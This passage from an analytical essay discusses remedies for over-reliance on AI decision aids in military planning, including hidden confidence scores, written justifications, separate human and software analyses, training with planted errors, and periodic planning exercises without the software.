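Talbert proposes a milder version, in which the system shows its recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. This would stop analysts from accepting a recommendation just because it is marked "92 per cent", but the recommendation would still anchor their judgement. Hiding the score also withholds information that people may use well. The cadets responded sensibly to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, so a staff should hide the score for the individual plan but show the tool's testing record. Talbert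 reports no trial of the measure and would use it selectively, because even a short delay could be fatal in missile defense.

Talbert also wants the person who authorises a strike to give a one-sentence reason. For a campaign plan, the sentence might be "We chose the convoy because the smaller port can unload 600 tonnes a day." Writing it takes a minute and shows which assumption somebody needs to check. Talbert recognises that the practice can become a formality. An officer in a hurry could have a language model write the sentence, which would defeat the purpose. Talbert reports no test of this practice either, or of a related suggestion that questioning a recommendation should take no more clicks than approving it.

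Chapa and Cantu propose fixed points for consulting the model but did not test the idea. A staff could go further by having people and software analyse the mission separately, then comparing the results at scheduled times before anyone develops a plan. Three two-hour comparisons would take six of the headquarters' 72 hours, plus the time for the duplicate work. The most useful result would be a disagreement, such as a tool listing the port at 600 tonnes and a logistics officer listing it at 300. The comparison would miss an error that both sides took from the same outdated survey.

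Training is the remedy armed forces can most easily impose. Kahn argues that they have an advantage over companies here because they control their users' training and procedures. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards, so that people understand a system's limits before they use it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would train commanders and technical staff as well as operators. But a short course could backfire. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite research in which people with only slight familiarity with a technology became overconfident in it. Instructors could address this by planting errors in a tool's plans and telling students afterwards which ones they missed, though too many errors would teach officers to distrust a tool that is usually right.

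Practice without the tool guards against both skill loss and network failure. A headquarters could, for example, disconnect its planning software once a quarter and produce a course of action using maps, telephones and paper. This would take several days of a busy staff's time, and the plan would probably be worse than the software's. If the staff recorded how long each exercise took and which facts it missed, it would learn within a few years whether its skills were declining, which cannot be determined from the current warnings about skill loss.
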